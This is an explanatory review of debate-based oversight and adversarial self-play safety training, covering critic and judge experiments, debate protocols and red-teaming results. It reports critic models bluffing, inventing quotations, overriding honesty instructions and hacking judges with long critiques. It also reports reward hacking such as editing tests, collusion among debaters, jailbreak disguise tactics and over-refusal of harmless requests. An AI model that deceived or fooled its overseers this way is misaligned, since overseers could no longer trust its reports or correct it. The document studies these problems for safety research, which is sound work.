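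The critic's behaviour is less encouraging. It was prompted to deceive by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Defending a wrong solution reduces the critic's reward, but successfully attacking a correct one increases it. Under the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout reinforcement learning. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as with a normal critic, though the judge's verdicts were worse.

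Training could also override an instruction to be honest. In most of the main runs, the critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm that a solution was right when it found no flaw. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way as a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution.

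The generator and the critic shared the same weights, so a single model learned to stop deceiving as a generator while it learned to bluff as a critic. If the competition had given the model a general aim of honesty, the critic should have become more honest too. The results fit the more modest claim that competition changes which behaviour is rewarded.

An instruction to plant errors gives a model only a weak aim. For a stricter test, researchers could first train a model to plant errors without being told to, then train it against a critic and look for planted errors after removing the critic. The accuracy figures here come from the generator's first answer, before the critic has responded, so the critic cannot have corrected that answer. But the generator's standard prompt warns that an opponent will scrutinise its work, so the figures do not show how it behaves when it expects no scrutiny.

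In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues instead describe debate mainly as a way to prevent misalignment. They worry that a model rewarded for small abuses, such as editing the tests its code is supposed to pass, may come to act as if the ends justify the means. If a critic catches the abuse, training does not reward it, and the broader aim may never form. But they say that models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. The mathematics experiments support only the first step of the argument for prevention, since they measured reward hacking and not the aims it might produce.

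### Critics that win by misleading the judge

A critic can exploit the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. If the critic wins whatever the answer, correct and incorrect solutions both earn close to zero, and the generator gets little signal about which is better. The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can fit its attack to a particular solution, while the generator has to write a solution that withstands any attack.

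Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer prevented the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think that current models probably need some restriction of this kind, and that without one a critic will usually learn to hack the judge. However, a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. The 150-word critics were also more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy held up.

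Even under the limit, many critiques were poor. Some identified steps that the generator had skipped, but others quibbled over details like whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The normal judge gave these quibbles a few votes but rarely a majority. The weakened judge was much easier to sway. With that judge, the critic made up quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and wrote in capitals.

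In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Its bluffing was therefore not due to an inability to recognise correct work. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for honest persuasion to earn rewards reliably. A better critic may therefore be of limited use until the judge is better at recognising a good argument.

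The researchers are willing to tolerate some lying by the critic, which their post compares to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer, so the critic's claims never reach a user. This justification would be stronger if the critic were a separate model. The two roles share weights, so the model keeps what it learned from writing critiques even though the critiques are discarded. The experiments did not measure whether this makes the model more willing to mislead users, and the same question remains open for bluffing in poker.

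Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model in both roles on mathematics problems. The generator's accuracy rose during training, and under a weak judge it rose more with a critic than without one. But the judge's verdicts got worse, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

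Accuracy could rise while the judge became less reliable because of the kind of mistake the judge made. In the imaginary example above, the judge fooled by the critic accepts 29% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer is still far more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. The judge fooled by the generator accepts 99% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, so being correct improves the generator's chances much less. A generator can still learn a good deal from a harsh judge, as long as the judge does not reject everything.

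Several differences might explain why critics did more damage in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led the team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The same cap applied to the critiques, so they could be several times longer than a 150-word limit would allow. The weak judge was also small, with 8 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues saw similar bluffing when they weakened their own judge, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to.

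### Whether the critic needs training too

A critic might help simply because the judge reads an objection before it votes. If so, developers could prompt an ordinary model to criticise instead of training one against the generator. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, examined this possibility in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026).

The group used selection as a low-compute substitute for training. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, visual-puzzle and formal-proof problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model read each solution-critique pair and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions simulates a better-trained generator, and choosing the most damaging of several critiques simulates a better-trained critic.

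Suppose solution X scores 0.9 after one critique and 0.3 after another, while solution Y scores 0.6 and 0.5. X averages higher if the critic picks a critique at random (0.6 to 0.55), but Y scores higher if the critic always picks the more damaging one (0.5 to 0.3). If solutions that still score well after the most damaging critique are more often correct, optimising the critic should raise the generator's accuracy.

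Adding an ordinary critic helped. On the coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, and a critic corrected this. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over them, and picking the harshest added little.

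The coding average hid variation between problems. On five of the ten problems, the optimised critic helped because it could find an input on which the program failed. On another, it did harm because it had to argue that such an input existed, though even its strongest critiques could not identify one.

Some of the successful critiques were themselves partly wrong. One program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching path. A critique tested it on a starting point with two neighbours and claimed that the correct average was 4 steps, not the program's 6. The critique reduced the judge's approval to zero. The program was wrong, but the correct average is 5: one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The judge had to give a one-word verdict without written reasoning, which made the claim hard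 to check. The group later let the judge reason on the coding problems and found the same overall pattern.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, a generator trained against a frozen critic did no better than one trained without any critic, so they consider it essential to train both together. They give no figures for these runs. The other study used 28 problems, which is too few to rule out a small benefit, but a larger sample would have been expensive because the main model's responses alone cost about $500 per problem.

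The difference between selection and training may explain much of the disagreement. Selection can only choose among responses the model already writes, one problem at a time, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that tricks spread like this. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the model's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

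A generator in training could therefore learn a general way to exploit a fixed critic, just as the SPIRAL model stopped improving once it had learned to beat a fixed opponent. A critic that trains alongside the generator might adapt. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that optimising the critic may matter only once the generator has begun to exploit the ordinary critic. Its experiments may have ended before that happened.

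The critic also has to know something the judge does not, as Elasky and colleagues found with untrained critics. Most of the benefit in their tests came from the critic's initial agreement or disagreement with the answer, and further rebuttals made no difference. Wells and colleagues also saw the critic lose its value when they replaced their weak judge with a copy of the model they were training. The new judge recognised correct answers almost perfectly from the start, and the runs with and without a critic became hard to tell apart.

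All these experiments used problems with answers that a program could check. Such problems suit a critic because a judge can often confirm a valid objection by redoing a calculation. Developers most need AI judges for tasks like assessing essays and policy recommendations, where there is no calculation to redo. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive or flattering arguments would be much harder to tell from sound ones in such tasks.

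## Whether the honest side wins a debate

Debate training moves a model towards whatever wins debates. If a persuasive lie can beat a true answer, the model will learn to lie, however hard its opponent argues. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, based on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They supported the claim with a theorem and a small experiment, but considered whether it holds for any particular judge and subject an empirical question.

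### Why a lie should be hard to defend

In the original proposal, two copies of a model see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Each copy chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and her rival, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full case for either destination would branch into hundreds of considerations, such as beaches and average temperatures, but the debate follows only one branch because a good debater spends each turn on the point most likely to decide the matter.

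A debater who lies is at a disadvantage because a false answer needs support from further claims, at least one of which must also be false, and the opponent chooses which claim to attack. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range. She correctly puts four below 8, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11, which is right, and two from 12 to 15, which is wrong. After Bob challenges that range and then two smaller ones, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of about a million numbers, Bob would need 20 challenges instead of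 four.

The theorem generalises this example. A procedure is "polynomial-time" if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, and computer scientists treat such procedures as reasonably quick. A quick judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to answer. If a model gives it a solution to check, it can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify, like a large sudoku. Irving and colleagues prove that debate lets a quick judge settle every problem in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. The proof relies on the fact that any such problem can be rewritten as a game, which the debaters then play. In this game, Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she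 has another good move, and so on until a quick check comes out in her favour.

The theorem assumes optimal play. Alice must find a winning statement whenever one exists, and Bob must find the best reply, however much computation this takes. In the prime-counting example, Bob could trap Alice only because he knew the right count for every range. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

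In theory, judging can be quick. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the number of places the judge must look at in the transcript grows only logarithmically with the question's length, so doubling that length adds at most a roughly constant amount of reading.

The experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see it. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a neural network, identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar was counted as the winner if it could have won with any of the nine false digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

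The honest side's advantage depended heavily on the rules. If the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, it could change its answer as the evidence came in, which made it much harder to catch. The honest program then won only 74.4% of debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not produce honest debaters or keep them honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The researchers also considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent measure of honesty to base the reward on, so the two could collude by telling consistent lies.

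### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit this. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate, even though both may know it is there.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use factoring to show how an honest debater can know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. Take a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. To support this, she divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob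 has run the test, so he knows that a factor exists, but he can only guess which range it is in. If he picks the right one, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges. His chance of guessing right five times in a row is 1 in 100,000.

A judge could run the same test and ignore Alice's argument, so this particular lie would fail. But on questions with no such shortcut, an honest Bob would lose almost every debate, and training would reward Alice for a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments emerged without prompting in earlier debate experiments, and they suspect that debaters would tend towards them in some settings.

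Their solution, prover-estimator debate, gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If the judge settles that claim, Alice receives

s(t − p),

where p is Bob's estimate, t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if she called the estimate too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob receives the opposite.

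In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and calls his estimate too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, but once in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using computation comparable to Alice's, can always find estimates that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The full protocol runs for several rounds and also rewards Alice for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates from one round to the next.

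This protection makes some honest arguments fail. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on all ten of her claims, and all ten are correct. Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each claim, so Alice gains little by correcting him. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the obfuscated one, and it rejects both.

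An honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only if she can answer every claim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each supporting claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. When a conclusion needs all ten of its supporting claims, ρ is 10. When it needs only a majority and two thirds of the claims support it, ρ is 4, however many claims there are. Bob's protection against a dishonest prover does not require stability, so an unstable argument makes debate less useful but not less safe.

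The guarantee is also only an average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. It applies to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob tailors his own to it. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to break her argument into small pieces. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

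### Random checks on sturdy arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her answer into claims and states whether each is true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few claims. Otherwise, he picks one claim at random for the next round, with the claims that matter most more likely to be picked. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

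Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some assumption, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has a 26% chance of finding one of these by picking a paper from her list at random. If she had listed only 50 papers, being wrong about one could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might be as low as 2%. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

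The chance of catching a lie falls with every round, because Bob has to pick a false claim each time. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, it could be as low as 1 in 64. But repeating the debate 200 times will expose a false answer at least 95% of the time. If there were 99 claims at each step, checking every claim would take about 970,000 checks.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it a more stable target for training. Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her claims. He doesn't need to know which claims are false, or even estimate how likely each one is to be true.

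The protocol has the same two conditions for honest arguments, and the stability condition will be hard to remove. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. A mathematical proof that needs all of its thousand steps has a ρ of 1,000. In a criminal trial, a chain of custody with 30 handovers has a ρ of 30, because one bad handover breaks it. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check, so that debate is used only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

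Neither paper tests its protocol on language models. Both also assume that the judge's answer to the final, simplest question is correct.

### How well people judge debates

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice starts with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that the judge rejects, even though both debaters know they are true.

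*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who had already formed an opinion. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Each judge picked the statement that seemed right, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers analysed the decisions of 507 people across all their experiments.

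In the basic version, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In a comparison group, where a single AI expert argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The improvement is less impressive because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so anything that made people doubt their first answer would have moved their accuracy towards 50%. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debates and 53 after, and 92 people guessing would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debates probably corrected more mistakes than they caused, but the result is weaker evidence that they made people reliable judges. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

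Combining judgements helped more. The accuracy of group votes weighted by each judge's confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges brought no further improvement. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% across the combined sample. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so a developer who relied only on those would discard most judgements.

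### How well AI models judge debates

A developer who trains a model on millions of debates cannot pay people to judge them all, so most of the judges would have to be AI models. Carro and colleagues gave the same task to several models weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
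| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Gemma, a small open model, declined significantly, from fairly accurate before the debates to no better than random guessing after them.

One explanation is that most of these models had already learned the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. Two earlier studies, both from 2024, fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little benefit over asking the judge directly. Debate may help mainly by giving the judge missing information, and less by helping it weigh what it already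 has.

Carro and colleagues studied judges with mistaken beliefs by instructing some models to start from a false view of the topic. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to answer authentically from the assigned view and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept the false view may just have been following the first instruction.

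In the same study, panels of judges discussed a debate before giving their final answers. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time, so being right did not make them more likely to keep their answer. When the panels mixed different models and personas, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8% of the time, and the discussion improved accuracy. Copies of one model probably make similar mistakes, so adding more of them does little to correct an error.

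Elasky and colleagues tested whether AI judges do better when they hear a critic as well as the proposer's defence. The critic helped in three of five pairings of judge and proposer, even though the judge could see the whole problem. The judges' score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. On visual puzzles, adding the critic raised the score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. On coding problems, it raised the score by 14.0 points when a smaller Qwen model judged a large one, or by 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, also on coding problems, the score changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance.

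The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. The gap in their problem-solving ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. The large Qwen model solved 73.7% of the coding problems and its judge solved 65.2%, and the critic helped. In another pairing the gap was wider, at 65.2% and 52.0%, but the critic did not help. Developers who have some problems with known answers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

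### Oversight of much stronger systems

Debate is meant for systems far more capable than their judges, but most of these experiments used judges that were only somewhat weaker. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, the study used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest to detect hidden flaws in code, and a war game. It measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. For the same Elo gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger. The study also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to oversee the next.

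Developers could keep each gap small by using more steps, but then every step would have to work. If each of five steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 59% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with the need for a critic that outperforms the judge. Both can be true if debate works best with a moderate gap between the debaters and the judge, since a judge that is far too weak cannot tell whether an objection is sound. Carro and colleagues tentatively explain their results this way, with Claude Sonnet 4 perhaps too close to the debaters and Gemma too far behind. Their human judges do not fit this explanation easily, because they presumably knew the least compared with the debaters, yet improved the most.

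## Training attackers and defenders against each other

In adversarial safety training, the rival writes questions meant to draw out a bad answer, whereas a debater attacks an answer the model has already given. Developers have reason to train models this way because some people get harmful help from language models by disguising their requests. A prompt that does this successfully is called a jailbreak, and searching for such weaknesses is called red-teaming. Developers usually collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist them, but if the collection stays the same, the model may learn to spot those tricks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

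A model can avoid giving harmful help by refusing every request, so the training also has to discourage over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a question about killing weeds.

### A game with one model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt that is either plainly harmful or harmless. It has to make a harmful seed look more innocent while keeping it harmful, or a harmless seed look more suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A classifier called WildGuard then acts as the judge, labeling whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether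 the answer was a refusal.

The attacker and defender both reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning. The attacker can therefore plan how to disguise its prompt without revealing the plan, and the defender can work out a prompt's real purpose.

The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the reverse. The attacker receives the opposite of each. If both parts are worth one point, the main outcomes are:

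| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Harmless seeds are included to discourage the defender from refusing everything. If every prompt were harmful, blanket refusal would always earn the full 2 points. When half the prompts are harmless, blanket refusal averages 1 point, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2. The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving whether each seed is harmful or harmless, which keeps the mix balanced. Both roles earn a bonus for following the required format.

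### What the equilibrium guarantees

The idealised game is zero-sum, and its objective is

min over A, max over D, of E[r(x, y)],

where the attacker A chooses a prompt x, the defender D gives an answer y, r is the judge's score and E is the average over many rounds. An unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and other safe answers score 0 or more. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

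At equilibrium, the defender answers no prompt unsafely. It can always refuse and score 0, so its average must be at least 0, or it would gain by switching to refusal. If it answered some prompt unsafely, for a score of −1, the attacker could send that prompt every time and lower the average to −1. The attacker would gain by switching, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, the theorem doesn't rule it out, and the defender can exploit the judge's errors as debaters do. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training one model with a different judge and still scoring it with WildGuard. It scored slightly better than the model trained with WildGuard, so the gains probably didn't come only from fitting one judge. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge, alongside the attacker and defender.

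The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. A defender that gave a harmful answer one time in ten and scored 1 the other nine times would still average 0.8 on that prompt, well above zero.

A more serious problem is that training may never reach an equilibrium. The argument assumes the attacker will find any prompt that works, however obscure. KataGo trained through self-play for years without finding the ring attack, and an attacker that shares the defender's weights may well share its blind spots.

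The rewards used in practice also differ from those in the theorem. With the point values above, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge has labelled harmless loses one point and gains one, so it scores 0 and passes the theorem's test. Liu and colleagues treat the bonuses for format and faithful rewriting as constraints on the players, and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game. But the first step of the proof requires that the defender be able to refuse every prompt, and one of their constraints bars it from refusing harmless ones. A repaired proof would have to let the defender refuse only harmful prompts, which assumes that it can recognise them.

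### How much the contest adds

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 benchmarks. They report that self-play cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95%. That figure comes from undisguised harmful requests, most of which the Llama model tested was already refusing. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The four models that had already had ordinary safety training showed a relative improvement of 33% to 45%, averaged over nine measures of how well a model refuses harmful requests.

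The effect is easier to see on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a large collection of test prompts. The table compares self-play with training the same model on a fixed set of prompts. The last row shows a Llama model whose safety training had been removed.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After fixed prompts | After self-play | Harmless requests answered before | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
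| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 80.6% |

Self-play beat fixed prompts for every model, but fixed prompts alone achieved between 64% and 90% of the reduction. On a set of jailbreaks found in the wild, self-play did worse than fixed prompts for each of the first four models, by a point or less. It did well on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seed prompts for training. Because the attacker writes extra prompts, self-play also trained on 50% more examples, which might account for some of its lead.

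Attacks that adapt to the model were harder to stop. Across three automated attack methods and three Qwen models, self-play reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 31%. The most persistent method, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, drew out 44 of 50 harmful behaviours (88%) from the 7B model before self-play and 40 (80%) afterwards.

The training made models refuse more harmless requests, as the table shows, and weakened some of their general abilities. With reinforcement learning alone, the 14B model's win rate against GPT-4o on everyday requests fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The researchers raised it to 38.1% by also training the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary prompts, and all the results in the table include this step. Even with this step, the four ordinary models became 6 to 8.5 percentage points worse at following precise instructions, such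 as those about length and format. Training on fixed prompts caused similar losses, so the competition was probably not the cause. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed.

Private reasoning greatly increased the share of harmless requests that Llama answered, but made little difference for Qwen. Without private reasoning or the extra training on ordinary prompts, Llama answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. With private reasoning, it answered 85.2%. The 14B Qwen model answered 94.8% without private reasoning and 95.5% with it.

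The contest had a clearer effect on the attacker. Its prompts were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a defender that never changed. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its prompts, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic appeared in at most 30%. Like the SPIRAL model that trained against a fixed opponent, the attacker with the fixed defender could keep repeating whatever worked.

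### The case against a shared model and opposite rewards

When the attacker and defender share one set of weights, the defender's tendency to refuse can spread to the attacker. In Llama, the attacker declined to write 25% of the attacks that the researchers sampled. The Qwen models almost never refused as attackers, so they learned to write attacks in that role and to resist them as defenders. Like the model that learned both to solve problems honestly and to bluff as a critic, they learned different behaviour for each role rather than a general aversion to harm.

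Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against this design in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. In their view, a model that will write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is unsafe as a defender. They also object to giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. An attacker that learned to do this would teach the defender little about real attacks.

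The second objection has force if the judge compares the quality of answers. WildGuard instead assigns three labels, and it would presumably classify gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, so a Self-RedTeam defender would earn full reward for answering a harmless prompt with gibberish. This is a separate flaw, which may help explain why reinforcement learning alone damaged the quality of everyday answers.

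The alternative, AdvGame, trains two separate models. When the seed request is harmful, the defender is rewarded for steering the user towards related, safe information, and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. When the seed request is harmless, the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker for making it deflect. Neither model gains from producing gibberish. The attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse, which is the error developers want to train away.

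AdvGame also changes the judging. The judge sees two answers and picks the better one, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing answers than at giving each a score. To keep training stable, slowly updated averages of the two models write the prompts and answers. Paulus and colleagues compared the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Measure | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
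| Harmful answers, HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Harmful answers, jailbreaks found in the wild | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| Harmful answers, attacks refined in plain language | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Harmful answers, attacks using unreadable text | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

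AdvGame was far safer against attacks in readable language, the only kind it trains on, and it kept its general ability. The improvement had a bigger drawback on Llama, where the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Self-RedTeam answered almost as few, at 72.8%.

The comparison changes several things at once, including the judge and the amount of computation, so it does not show that separate weights or swapped rewards made the difference. AdvGame used 16 high-end processors for up to 48 hours, while a typical Self-RedTeam run used four for two to four hours. A version of AdvGame that kept the separate models and swapped rewards but scored answers individually, as Self-RedTeam does, gave harmful answers to 14.9% of HarmBench attacks, only slightly better than Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. On WildJailbreak, its rate of 22.3% was much better than Self-RedTeam's.

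Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When the attacker learned only the required format and never improved at attacking, the defender's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Scoring answers individually raised it to 30.8%, and dropping the averaged models raised it to 49.5%. An improving attacker helped, but the defender got 87% of its improvement on this test without one.

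### Stronger and more varied opponents

A learning attacker may contribute little if it starts out weak. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that when both models started untrained, the defender soon dominated, because blocking a weak attack is easier than inventing a good one. As in games, neither side learns much from such a lopsided contest, so the researchers trained the attacker alone first.

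A defender trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker gave harmful answers to 31.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 21.2% for one trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. But training against the larger attacker also reduced the share of harmless requests the defender answered, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

In this study, the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though it was competing against a defender that was also learning, and the defender remained weak against other styles of jailbreak. Two techniques for making the attacker's wording less repetitive did not fix this, because an attacker can phrase the same idea in many ways.

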